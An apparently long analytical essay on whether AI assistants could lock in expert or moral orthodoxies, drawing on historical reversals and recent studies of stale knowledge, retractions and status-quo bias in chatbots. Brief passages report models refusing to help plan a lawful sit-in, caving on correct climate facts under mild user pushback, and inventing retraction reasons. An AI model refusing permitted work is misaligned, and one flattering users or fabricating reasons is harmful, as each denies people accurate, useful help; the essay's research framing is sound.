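Fragmentation also gave Europe more persecutors. Michael Servetus, who had rejected Galen's pores and described the passage of blood through the lungs, escaped from Catholic custody in France in 1553, and Protestant Geneva burned him for heresy a few months later. Koyama and Xue cite research by Johnson and Koyama finding that legal fragmentation helped perpetuate large witch-hunts in seventeenth-century France. Publishers couldn't always reach readers across a border, either. By the late 1550s, two Antwerp printers who knew the Spanish market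 well still couldn't get around its tighter censorship, according to Reading Religion's *Church, Censorship and Reform in the Early Modern Hapsburg Netherlands*. Mokyr seems right that dissenters had a chance of escape, but that chance depended on where they went and whether their work could get back to readers at home.

### Five ways out

Five exit routes recur in these cases: a rival jurisdiction, a cheaper medium, visible practical failure, surviving texts and a change of patron. (Whether they would work against AI-mediated lock-in is a separate question.)

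Monopolies of knowledge usually ended fastest when their patron changed. Soviet genetics returned soon after Khrushchev fell, and the literary inquisitions stopped under Qianlong's successors. But a new political alignment can also strengthen an orthodoxy. *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*, by Comino, Galasso and Graziano, describes how Venice's printers worked almost uncensored until 1547, when a shift in the European balance of power brought the republic closer to the Pope.

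Rival jurisdictions and surviving texts mostly preserved alternative ideas until somebody could use them, which could take a long time. Only three copies of Servetus's book are known to survive, and his account of the lungs went largely unnoticed until the 1690s. Cheaper media such as woodblock printing helped more people publish, but a Chinese emperor could still punish authors afterwards.

Practical failures persuaded people only when they could connect them to the doctrine and say so. The Qing court could hardly overlook foreign troops in Beijing, but physicians could lose patients for centuries without learning that bleeding had harmed them. Galen's anatomy lasted far longer than Lysenko's biology, although no police enforced Galen's. Four cases can't establish a rule, but they give little reason to think that the most violent orthodoxies last longest. An orthodoxy that depends on one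 ruler can fall with that ruler, while one that thousands of teachers pass on in good faith doesn't depend on any one person.

All four cases share a selection problem, because historians could recognise them as enforced errors only after they fell. If an orthodoxy had destroyed every rival text and never lost power, its doctrines would probably look like ordinary knowledge. Mistakes that people corrected within a few years rarely become famous, which biases the sample in the other direction. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often societies escape or how long it usually takes. In 1562 the Franciscan friar Diego de Landa burned the Maya books he found in Yucatán, and only four Maya books are now known to survive. Historians know about the fire largely because Landa wrote about it himself.

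## What do AI answers do when the experts are wrong or change their minds?

A language model trained on medieval medical books would have repeated Galen's errors, as medical teachers did, however carefully it answered. The later rejection of those errors was a consensus reversal, in which most experts come to reject a view that most experts had held. An assistant that follows expert opinion will be wrong before a reversal because the experts are wrong. It may keep giving the old answer afterwards because most of its training text predates the reversal.

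### Ulcers, continents and peanuts

In 1985 most gastroenterologists thought that excess acid caused stomach and duodenal ulcers and that stress and smoking contributed. They prescribed drugs such as cimetidine, which reduced the acid and healed the ulcers, but the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking the drugs. Doctors had reason to ignore bacteria, because in 1954 the American doctor E. D. Palmer had reported finding none in stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients.

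Two Australians, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, disagreed. In 1984 they reported in *The Lancet* that they had found curved bacteria, later named *Helicobacter pylori*, in all 13 of their patients with duodenal ulcers and in 18 of the 22 with gastric ulcers. This was only a correlation, and the bacteria might have settled in tissue that was already damaged. Marshall then drank a culture of the bacteria and developed an inflamed stomach, but no ulcer. A trial he and his colleagues published in 1988 was more persuasive. Healed ulcers came back within a year in 21% of patients whose infection had cleared and in 84% of those still infected. In 1994 an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics.

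In 1985, an AI assistant that followed expert consensus would have told someone with an ulcer that they had too much acid and might need cimetidine for years. A thorough assistant might have added, accurately, that a small Australian group suspected an infection but most specialists doubted it.

The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then moved apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, the same fossils turn up on both sides of the Atlantic, and glaciers had left marks in places that are now hot. But Wegener couldn't name a force strong enough to move a continent, and the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that the ones he suggested were far too weak. Wegener also trusted faulty measurements that showed Greenland moving several metres a year. Many geologists explained the fossils by land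 bridges that had since sunk. An AI assistant in 1930 would have called continental drift an interesting idea that most geologists rejected for lack of a mechanism, and it would have been right that the mechanism was missing. Most geologists accepted the idea only in the 1960s, when surveys of the sea floor showed that new crust forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outward.

The advice on peanuts had much less evidence behind it. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics told parents of children at high risk of allergy to keep peanuts from them until the age of three, and British officials had said something similar two years earlier. This was a reasonable-sounding precaution, but no trial supported it. The London allergist Gideon Lack and his colleagues noticed that peanut allergy was rare in Israel, where babies commonly eat a peanut snack. In 2008 they reported that 1.85% of Jewish schoolchildren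 in Britain had the allergy, against 0.17% in Israel. They then ran a trial with 640 high-risk infants, which they published in 2015. By the age of five, 17.2% of those who had avoided peanuts were allergic, against 3.2% of those who had eaten them regularly. American guidelines switched to early introduction in 2017. An assistant asked by a worried parent in 2005 would have repeated the official advice, which was probably causing some of the allergies it was meant to prevent.

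Better assistants could have helped somewhat. In 2005 an assistant could have told parents that the advice rested on no trials. In 1985 it could have mentioned Warren and Marshall. But it couldn't have determined that they were right, because dissenters who turn out to be wrong often look much like those who turn out to be right at first. In the 1960s some American surgeons treated ulcers by freezing the patient's stomach because of promising early reports. In 1969 a trial found that this worked no better than a sham procedure.

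### Models that have read only old text

These imagined answers all come from people who know what happened later. In principle, researchers could do better by asking a model trained on nothing written after the year in question.

Telling a present-day model to pretend it's 1930 doesn't work well. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that such prompts don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge bears only indirectly on the question. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave a modern model examples of period prose and found that its own writing still didn't match the period. When they trained it further on such prose, its writing fooled an automated judge but not human readers. They tentatively conclude that simulating a historical outlook may require training a model on period text from the start.

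Several groups have now trained language models on text from before a cutoff date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a model trained on English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, which is about half the size of talkie. A third family, Ranke-4B, has versions with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, according to the overview of such models in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026). Historians hope to use these models to reconstruct what people of a period believed, as the Zurich team behind Ranke-4B explains in Broadstreet's *History LLMs*.

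The models seem to reflect their periods. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie's answers treat a second world war as doubtful and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and railways. Luo and colleagues gave several of these models short descriptions of events from 1700 to 2025 and measured how improbable the wording was under each model. The improbability rose around each model's cutoff and stayed higher for later events, but there was no such rise for an ordinary modern model.

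But the models do poorly on questions about events from before their cutoff. In tests by Luo and colleagues, the best version of TypewriterLM gave the right year and some real information only 6.2% of the time, compared with 34.5% for Talkie. Later facts also leak into the training data. Talkie can name the American president of 1936 and give some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced one leak, about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a series that a library had catalogued under the year of its first volume. So if a 1930 model defended Wegener, its answer might reflect good reasoning from the evidence or a misdated geology journal in its training data.

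Its answer also might not match what the experts of 1930 thought. Books from Harvard's library make up nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's training text, and most of that text is from the nineteenth century, so the model's answers may reflect views decades older than its cutoff. Present-day AI also affects how these models answer. Talkie's developers used Anthropic's Claude to judge its answers during post-training, and an earlier version wrote in listicles as a result.

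Luo and colleagues and Levine and colleagues mostly tested general abilities and knowledge of events, so their results don't settle how a model would answer a question that scientists still dispute. A useful experiment would be to ask the same disputed question of models with successive training cutoffs. ChronoGPT, built for forecasting, has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, a period that covers the whole reversal in advice about giving children peanuts. If the 2018 version's answer was still to wait until the child was three, that would give some idea of how long old text delays a new answer.

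### When everyone sees the same results

The philosopher Kevin Zollman used the ulcer case in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) to argue that scientists can abandon a good idea because they share their results too widely. In his model, each scientist estimates how often each of two treatments works and uses the one with the higher estimate. After each round, the scientists revise their estimates by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. If everyone drops the better treatment, nobody collects more data on it, so they never discover their mistake.

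A small invented example shows how this can happen. Everybody knows that the old treatment cures half of patients, but nobody knows yet that the new one cures 60%. Six researchers, A to F, mildly favour the new one, as if each had already seen it work in 3 patients out of 5. Each tries it on two patients. Both of D's patients recover, E and F have one recovery each, and A, B and C have none, which makes 4 recoveries out of 12.

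If all six see all the results, each counts 3 + 4 = 7 successes in 5 + 12 = 17 patients, or 41%. That is below the old treatment's success rate, so they all go back to the old treatment permanently. Any total of five or fewer recoveries would have had this effect, and the chance of that is about 16% even though the new treatment is better.

Now suppose the six are in a circle, and each hears only from their two neighbours. C, D and E together had 3 recoveries in 6 patients, so D's estimate becomes 6 successes out of 11, or 55%. E's becomes 7 out of 11. D and E keep using the new treatment while the other four give it up. If D's next two patients both recover, that news raises C's estimate from 5 out of 11 to 7 out of 13. That is above half, so C starts using the new treatment again.

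In Zollman's simulations, groups whose members shared all their results agreed sooner but settled on the worse treatment more often. Stubbornness could reduce this risk, as isolation did, because scientists with strong initial opinions kept testing for longer. But scientists who were both stubborn and isolated stayed divided for too long. The group benefits only if the disagreement eventually ends, which is why Zollman's title includes the word "transient".

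Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor replied in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) that the effect appears in the model only when there are few researchers, each collects little data, and the two options are almost equally good. In the example above, if each researcher had treated 50 patients instead of two, the chance that the first shared results would put everybody off would fall from 16% to about 0.02%, and sharing everything would just be faster.

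Ulcer research doesn't fit the model very neatly either. Palmer had plenty of patients, but he missed the bacteria because his stain showed them poorly. More data of the same kind wouldn't have corrected the error. Somebody had to look again with a different method, despite a large published study suggesting there was nothing to find.

If most researchers consulted the same assistant, science would become more like Zollman's fully connected group, because everyone would get much the same summary of the same results. That would probably do little harm in fields with big trials and large effects. It would be more worrying in a small field with noisy data, if researchers chose what to test based on the summary. Zollman's scientists always use the treatment they currently think is better, but a real scientist can think that acid is the more likely cause and still consider bacteria worth a year's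 work.

### How often following the experts goes wrong

Suppose experts agree on 1,000 claims, 50 of which are wrong. An assistant that always follows the experts is right 950 times. A critic might catch 30 of the 50 errors, which would be extraordinary, but also reject 70 true claims. That critic would be right only 910 times. To beat the assistant, a critic must be right in more than half of the cases where they disagree with the experts, and few people manage that outside their own specialty.

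But the follower is wrong on exactly the 50 claims that need correcting. If everybody follows the experts, the score stays at 950. If other people check the critic's 100 objections and accept the 30 good ones, everybody's score rises to 980, and the only loss is the time spent checking the 70 false alarms. Deferring to experts is a good policy for a patient partly because some researchers don't do it. An assistant that gives both the same answer serves the patient well, but it may steer the researcher away from the errors worth finding.

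The figure of 50 is invented, but medicine has some real ones. Vinay Prasad and colleagues reviewed ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine* for *A Decade of Reversal* (2013) and found 363 articles that tested a practice already in use. In 146 of them (40%), the practice was no better than what doctors had done before, or worse. Another 138 supported the practice, and the rest were inconclusive. Diana Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019) reviewed just over 3,000 randomised trials in three leading journals and counted 396 reversals, or about 13%. The two percentages aren't comparable, because many of the trials in the 2019 study tested new treatments, which had no established use to reverse.

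Neither of them is the share of medicine that is wrong. Researchers tend to test practices they already doubt, rather than accepted ones like setting a broken leg, and editors like surprising results.

Reviews by Cochrane, which summarises medical trials and updates its summaries, give another estimate. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, found 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, and the verdict had changed on 512 of them. Most of these changes were to or from "not enough information". The paper's totals imply that only about 115 verdicts, or 7 to 8% of the questions, switched directly between yes and no. Cochrane presumably updates a review when new trials have appeared, so verdicts probably change less often on questions with fewer new trials.

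At rates like these, following the experts is still the best simple rule for most questions. An assistant that tried to outguess them would have rightly told some people with ulcers in 1985 to take antibiotics, but it might also have told ulcer patients in 1965 to have their stomachs frozen, a treatment that turned out not to work.

### After the experts change their minds

A model's knowledge thins out well before its cutoff date. A paper from 2005 has had twenty years to spread through textbooks, news stories, patient leaflets and other papers, while a correction published shortly before the cutoff may appear only a few times in the training data.

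Vladika and colleagues could check this for OLMo 2, whose training data are public, and found that the titles of older Cochrane reviews tended to appear more often in the data. When they put the 512 changed questions to eight models released between 2023 and early 2025, the models gave the outdated verdict 32 to 41% of the time, but random guessing among the three possible verdicts would have produced it about a third of the time. The stronger evidence is that the models did worse on recent questions in general, and that their explanations often cited reviews from a decade or more ago.

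*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence. Its 721 multiple-choice questions cover recommendations that changed between two versions of a clinical guideline. The options included the current recommendation, the old one and two that were simply wrong. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the old one 15% of the time. For a small Llama model, the figures were 54% and 27%. All the models did gradually worse on newer guidelines, with no sudden drop at their training cutoffs.

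A model's stated cutoff can mislead because it gives the date of the newest text in the training data, not of the typical text. For *Dated Data* (2024), Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues tested models on successive versions of the same Wikipedia articles. The version each model predicted best was often considerably older than the stated cutoff would suggest. New copies of the web contain many old copies of pages, and developers' software for removing duplicates missed versions that differed slightly. Those models are now several generations old, and developers may have fixed some of this.

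Models are also bad at recalling what doctors used to recommend. When Guan and colleagues asked what the older guideline had recommended, the models were only 25 to 54% as accurate as they were on current guidelines. So the models sometimes repeat superseded advice as if it were current, yet often can't identify it when asked for it by date. That could matter for lock-in, because people who never learn that the advice has changed before have less reason to expect it to change again.

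### Retracted papers

A retraction is a small-scale reversal in which a journal withdraws a single paper. Retractions ought to be easy for an AI system to handle, since journals publish notices of them and the website Retraction Watch keeps a database.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without web access about 161 high-profile papers that had been retracted well before the models' cutoffs. In 82 to 88% of cases, the models said the paper had not been retracted. When they correctly reported a retraction, they often invented the reason. In many of the wrong answers, the models only noted that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction, so a different question might have produced more correct answers, but most users wouldn't ask about retraction.

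Web access helps, but less than one might hope. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025, with five tasks for each paper. ChatGPT 5 did best, getting all five tasks right for 8 of the papers. The three tools made specifically for research didn't manage this for any paper. When asked only for an overview of a topic, every tool cited the retracted paper without a warning in some cases, ranging from 2 to 8 of the 15. A separate study of 21 chatbots found that answers also vary from one attempt to the next, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*.

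Some of these failures are easy to fix by giving the tools better retraction data. MIT Technology Review tested research tools on 21 retracted papers in June 2025, and one called Consensus cited 18 of them without a warning. The company then added retraction data from several sources, and in August the tool cited only five, according to the article as quoted by beSpacific. Tay, a librarian, found in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* that the search tool Undermind often mentioned a retraction when the title in its records included the word "RETRACTED", but failed to when the word was missing, even though the retraction information existed elsewhere.

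### How far retrieval helps

A guideline is harder to handle than a retraction, because the system has to find the current version, choose it over everything else it has found, and apply it to the question. Guan and colleagues gave GPT-5 two different sets of search tools. Its accuracy on current guidelines rose from 79.7% to 85.3% with one set and fell to 76.6% with the other. The same tools changed GPT-4.1's accuracy by only about a percentage point in either direction. In one of the failures, the system found the right guideline along with web pages that conflicted with it, and gave the wrong answer.

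Even when models are given an updated guideline, they can fail to apply it fully. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the old recommendation and passages from the updated guideline for 1,709 changes. Answers from the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reflected the change 98% of the time and were clinically correct 92% of the time, but included everything in the revision only 78% of the time. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, did worst when a new recommendation had replaced the old one outright, the study's closest equivalent to a consensus reversal. It recognised 94.5% of those changes but fully applied only 41.1%.

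Another model did most of the grading, but two clinicians who checked 300 of the answers found a similar gap. They judged 144 of the answers incomplete, and 61 of those clinically wrong. Still, most of the incomplete answers didn't repeat the old view. Qwen3-4B repeated outdated advice in only 5.9% of its answers, and in 4.3% when the researchers told it to give priority to the new evidence. More often it left out a condition or got the strength of a recommendation wrong, which are real faults in medical advice but wouldn't freeze medicine in its present state.

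Outdated advice that does survive may be hard to spot. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can support a superseded cancer treatment with evidence that was valid under earlier standards. A patient who checks the reference will find a real study with the findings the model described.

People without AI have been slow to update too. In a 1997 US government survey, three years after experts recommended antibiotics for ulcers, about 60% of adults still blamed stress and only about a quarter named an infection. An assistant that found the current guideline and applied it imperfectly could easily have done better. So once experts have changed their minds and written down the new view, retrieval removes much of the danger that AI will preserve the old one, provided somebody maintains the records.

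Search helps much less before the official advice changes. In 1985 it would have found a large literature on acid and a few papers from Perth, and a system that summarised the results fairly would have recommended cimetidine. By 1990 it would also have found Marshall's trial, with its relapse rates of 21 and 84%. Whether a patient then heard about antibiotics would have depended on how the system weighed one good trial against decades of textbooks. A model that favoured existing policies might have kept recommending cimetidine until the official advice changed in 1994.

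## What happens to minority moral views when AI answers most questions?

People who campaign for a new moral standard nearly always start as a small minority, and they have no evidence as decisive as the ulcer trial results that Barry Marshall could eventually show doubting doctors. Facts help them, but they also have to get others to see something familiar as wrong. If the people they are trying to persuade ask an AI assistant about the issue, its default answer could affect whether the minority grows.

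### From norm entrepreneurs to a norm

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, describes the "life cycle" through which new norms spread. The paper is mainly about norms among states, but the life cycle also fits many changes within a society.

A new moral norm starts with norm entrepreneurs, people or groups who campaign to make it generally accepted. They have to persuade others, and often do so by breaking the rules of polite behaviour, as British suffragettes did when they smashed windows and chained themselves to railings. If enough people or states accept the norm, a cascade begins, and others join without having been persuaded, because they want to belong or to protect their reputation. Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point among states at roughly a third. About 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel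 landmines in May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. In the last stage, people internalise the norm and stop arguing about it, as most countries have with votes for women. Many new norms never reach the cascade.

AI assistants probably matter most in the first stage, when the campaign depends on strangers hearing an unfamiliar argument and taking it seriously.

### Abolition and same-sex marriage

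In 1730s Pennsylvania, Quakers were supposed to get approval from a committee, the Overseers of the Press, before publishing on matters of faith. Many leading Quakers owned slaves. Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who thought this a grave sin, bypassed the committee and had Benjamin Franklin, who wasn't a Quaker, print his book. The Quakers advertised in the newspapers that they hadn't approved it and disowned Lay. By 1754 the committee had some antislavery members, and it approved a much gentler essay by John Woolman. Four years later the Quakers' yearly meeting began to discipline members who bought or sold slaves, and in 1776 it told local meetings to expel those who refused to free theirs.

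In 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to end the British slave trade. They circulated a drawing of captives packed into the slave ship *Brookes*, and people who had never thought much about the trade saw the drawing on the walls of taverns and homes. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and passed a law to end slavery in most of the empire in 1833.

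Same-sex marriage gained acceptance faster. In 1972 the US Supreme Court dismissed a Minnesota couple's case in one sentence, saying it raised no substantial federal question. Gallup found that 27% of Americans supported same-sex marriage in 1996 and 60% did in 2015, shortly before the same court recognised the right. Support grew partly because younger people were replacing older ones. Even many gay activists had once thought marriage was the wrong goal, so a fair summary of the gay movement's aims in 1980 could easily have left it out.

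### A convention overturned by a quarter of the group

It is hard to tell from history how large a minority has to be to change a social convention. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested this by recruiting 194 people online and putting them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, players met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They gained ten cents if their names matched and lost ten cents if they didn't. Players saw only their own choice and their partner's, and every group soon settled on one name.

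Then the researchers' hidden confederates started typing a different name and stuck to it. In the five groups where the confederates made up 21% or less, an average of 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25 to 31%, between 72 and 100% of the others adopted it. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

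The researchers' model explains why the change is so abrupt. Each player remembers the last 12 names that partners used and picks the more common one. If confederates make up 21% of a large group and players settle ties by tossing a coin, about 1.5% of the ordinary players will meet the new name often enough to use it. This raises the name's share of all plays to about 22% and leads a few more players to switch, but the share levels off just below 23%. If confederates make up 25%, about 3.4% of the others switch at first, and the new name's share rises to 27.6%, then 29%, then 30%, and keeps growing until everybody uses it. The threshold is about 24.2%.

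This may not carry over to morals. The players had no reason to care what the face was called, whereas a slave owner stood to lose a fortune from abolition. Centola and colleagues also ran simulations in which people preferred the old convention twice as much as the new one, and a committed minority could still win. But preferring one name is different from thinking the other is wicked. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% isn't a universal figure, and *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) gives other estimates ranging from 3.5 to 40%.

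No one in the game campaigned to keep the old name either, whereas West Indian planters campaigned to keep slavery. In the simulations in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024), committed minorities of equal size on both sides cancelled each other out, and the established opinion kept its majority.

The game also rewards players only for agreeing. In the groups where the minority failed, everyone who tried the new name eventually went back to the old one because it paid better. A Quaker whom Woolman had convinced wouldn't have gone back to buying slaves just because most of his neighbours still bought them. Conviction lets a moral minority grow slowly before it reaches any threshold, but it can also keep opponents from changing their minds once the minority has passed one. So the 25% figure applies best to the cascade stage, when people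 mostly follow one another.

### How an assistant could act as a gatekeeper

The model gives a rough idea of how an assistant could affect a cascade. Suppose one in five of the names each player meets comes from an assistant that always gives the established name. By the same calculation, the committed minority would have to be about 34% of the group, instead of 24%, to start a cascade. If the assistant used each name as often as the players did, the threshold wouldn't change. The one-in-five figure is invented, but the calculation shows that an assistant could delay a change by repeating the majority view, without arguing against the minority.

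An assistant can also hinder a campaigner more directly, for example by refusing to help plan a lawful sit-in at a slaughterhouse. Refusals are annoying but easy to notice, and the campaigner can write the plan without help or try another assistant. Calling a view "fringe" is more subtle, because the label can be accurate about how few people hold the view, as it would have been for Lay's, and still suggest that the view is wrong.

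It is harder to notice when a view is left out. In July 2023 Hamish van der Ven and colleagues at the University of British Columbia asked four chatbots about the causes, consequences and solutions of nine environmental problems. The chatbots avoided radical solutions, and nearly all their answers left out the phrase "environmental justice", according to allAfrica's *AI Is Bad for the Environment*. None of them mentioned degrowth, the proposal that rich countries should deliberately produce and consume less, as t3n's *ChatGPT, Deepseek, Llama, Claude* reports. Even someone who thinks degrowth is a bad idea might expect it to appear somewhere in about 1,500 answers. But these models are very old now, and newer ones tend to give longer answers with more options.

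Minority views can also disappear when a model describes what people think. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) gave six models the demographic profiles of 978 survey respondents and compared the models' predictions with the respondents' actual answers. The predictions varied less than the real answers. A campaigner who used such a model to look for possible allies might overlook some.

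An assistant can soften a moral view when somebody asks it to improve a draft. In 1831 the American abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison wrote in the first issue of his newspaper that he did not wish to write about slavery with moderation. Many assistants would probably suggest a more measured tone. That could be good advice, since Woolman's gentle antislavery essay got past the Quaker committee and Lay's furious book didn't. But if assistants give everybody the same advice, a movement could lose writers like Lay, and Woolman may have sounded reasonable partly because Quakers had already heard Lay.

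Finally, an assistant can require more evidence for a change than for leaving things alone. Researchers have measured this directly.

### The Waterloo study

In *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026), Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested whether chatbots' policy advice depends on which option is already in place. In one example, a political staffer asks whether to pause wind turbines while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions savings by 1%, and the chatbot advises against it. In the other version, the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, and the same chatbot advises keeping it.

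ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports a test of six chatbots on 24 dilemmas. The researchers wrote the dilemmas by combining four topics (animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality) with three roles for the user and two phrasings. They set the size of the trade-off at every whole percentage from 1 to 100 and presented each case once as a new measure and once as an existing one, which made 4,800 prompts per chatbot and 28,800 responses in total. Another AI model sorted the responses into proceed, backtrack and unclear, and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

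About 70% of the chatbots' answers favored proceeding when the measure already existed, compared with about 34% when it was new. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern, so asking a second chatbot would often not have helped.

On average, the chatbots answered "proceed" 70% of the time for existing measures and 34% for new ones, so they backed existing measures about twice as often. Press reports often give the result as 7.5 times, which is a ratio of odds. The averages give an odds ratio of only about 4.5. The higher figure presumably comes from a statistical model that compares answers within the same scenario.

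The design isolates the effect of framing by changing the starting point while keeping the benefits and harms the same. Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) reports that the bias appeared whether the current course helped or harmed the climate, so it wasn't a bias against climate policy.

An alternative explanation is that chatbots simply tend to answer "no". In the turbine example, "no" to introducing the pause and "no" to repealing it both favour the status quo. Unless the two phrasings were meant to separate these explanations, a tendency to say "no" could account for part of the result. The distinction matters little to a campaigner who wants people to ask an assistant "Should we ban this?", because both tendencies favour "no".

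The chatbots may also have been partly reasonable. An existing policy has usually survived some scrutiny, people have made plans around it, and changing it has transition costs. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to check for bias. Someone who opposes both an increase and a decrease in something should explain why the present level is best, and transition costs can be a good explanation. Some gap is therefore justified, but it would take large transition costs to justify one as wide as that between 70 and 34%.

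The consumer questions gave weaker results. Chatbots were about four times as likely to recommend an electric car to a user who said they had owned one, but the researchers call this finding tentative. Answers about recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of status quo bias. For almost every region, though, the chatbots recommended electric cars less often than people there were buying them. The researchers suggest the training data may lag behind current habits.

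The researchers didn't measure whether anybody followed the advice or establish why the bias occurs, as Veja's *Inteligência artificial desestimula ações contra mudanças climáticas, aponta estudo* notes. The training data is one possible cause, because models tend to repeat its most common patterns, as *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) points out. People have the same bias. *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023) describes an Irish experiment in which people rated a street layout that favours walking and cycling lower when they read that it was planned than when they read that it already existed. This difference affected their ratings more than being a cyclist or a regular driver did.

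### Tests on other moral questions

An AI assistant may be worse for a moral minority than the average neighbour, because models do not only copy people. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a 2025 study in which Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared models with people. In moral dilemmas, the models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did, even when acting would have helped more people. They also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Cheung and colleagues think post-training probably causes these biases, in which case developers could reduce them.

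AI models' moral views about animals seem to roughly follow present custom. Monika Jotautaitė, Lucius Caviola and colleagues tested this in *Speciesism in AI* (2025) with about 1,000 statements that treat animals as mattering less because of their species. The models usually recognised the statements as speciesist but rarely condemned them. When asked for text justifying harm to animals, they often complied for farmed animals and refused for others. This difference matches how people treat pigs and dogs, though the animals' interests probably don't differ in a way that would justify it. On psychological questionnaires, however, the models expressed slightly less prejudice against animals than people did, so an animal advocate would probably get a more sympathetic hearing from them than from a randomly chosen adult.

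Small changes in wording can change the results of all such tests. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements could change when the options were called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". The Waterloo result is less affected because it averages over thousands of prompts, but a claim that a model "believes" eating meat is acceptable deserves little trust if it is based on a single question.

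Models also give way to the person they are talking to. Researchers from UNESCO and University College London found that models abandoned correct answers about climate science eight times out of ten when the user mildly disagreed, as Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* reports. An assistant this compliant can still keep minority views from being heard. It would have agreed with both Lay and a slave owner, when Lay needed the slave owner to hear an objection.

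### The case for a cautious assistant

Most fringe moral views do not turn out to be right. People remember Lay because his side won, and nobody has counted the campaigns that deserved to fail. Some of those succeeded for a while. In the early twentieth century, eugenicists had societies, exhibits at state fairs and the support of respected scientists. They persuaded more than 30 American states to pass laws allowing forced sterilisation, and doctors sterilised over 60,000 people under those laws. The eugenicists were norm entrepreneurs too, and an adviser would have been right to demand more evidence for forced sterilisation than for leaving people alone.

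Other minority views are dangerous even before they succeed. In the 1970s the Paedophile Information Exchange campaigned in Britain to abolish the age of consent, using the language of liberation, and for some years it was affiliated with a leading civil liberties group. An assistant that presented every unpopular cause sympathetically would have helped this one too.

Status quo bias also protects reforms after they succeed. The bias that would have made a chatbot cautious about abolishing slavery in 1787 would also make it cautious about bringing slavery back. Wynes and his colleagues want developers and users to know about the bias, but they don't want developers to remove it altogether, since it is useful in some settings. According to Sky News Arabia's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يؤثر في قراراتك.. دراسة تكشف انحيازا خفيا*, Wynes suggests asking a chatbot for arguments for doing something new. Nobody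 has shown that this removes the bias.

Campaigners are also among the people with most to gain from assistants. The London abolitionists needed printers, travelling agents and rich friends. A group of five people can now get help with leaflets, translations, legal questions and replies to objections for almost nothing. *Can AI persuade you to go vegan* (2025) describes research at the University of British Columbia that found language models more persuasive than people. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), every model was more persuasive when arguing the liberal side of two policy questions, one about the minimum wage, than the conservative side. Some of that difference may come from the participants rather than the models. Opponents can use the same tools, so a minority's net gain is likely to be smaller than its gain in output.

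This reply is convincing about campaigners but less so about the people they need to reach. Somebody who already opposes factory farming can get an assistant to make the case, and a mild bias in its default answers won't stop them. But a person who asks for a cheap chicken recipe hasn't asked for an argument about chickens, and most people would find an assistant that volunteered one unbearable. Campaigners have usually reached such people uninvited, as when the drawing of the slave ship *Brookes* hung on a tavern wall. An assistant that answers only what people ask can be fair to every view and still give a new one few chances to reach anybody who isn't looking for it.

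## Does belief change depend on new generations, and would AI tutors slow it?

Someone who has eaten meat for sixty years may never accept that it is wrong, whatever a campaigner or an assistant tells them, while their grandchildren might accept it without much argument. The physicist Max Planck wrote in his autobiography that science works this way too, and that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a generation grows up already knowing it, not because the opponents are convinced. If he was right, what AI tells children matters far more for lock-in than what it tells adults.

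### Darwin's readers and the geologists

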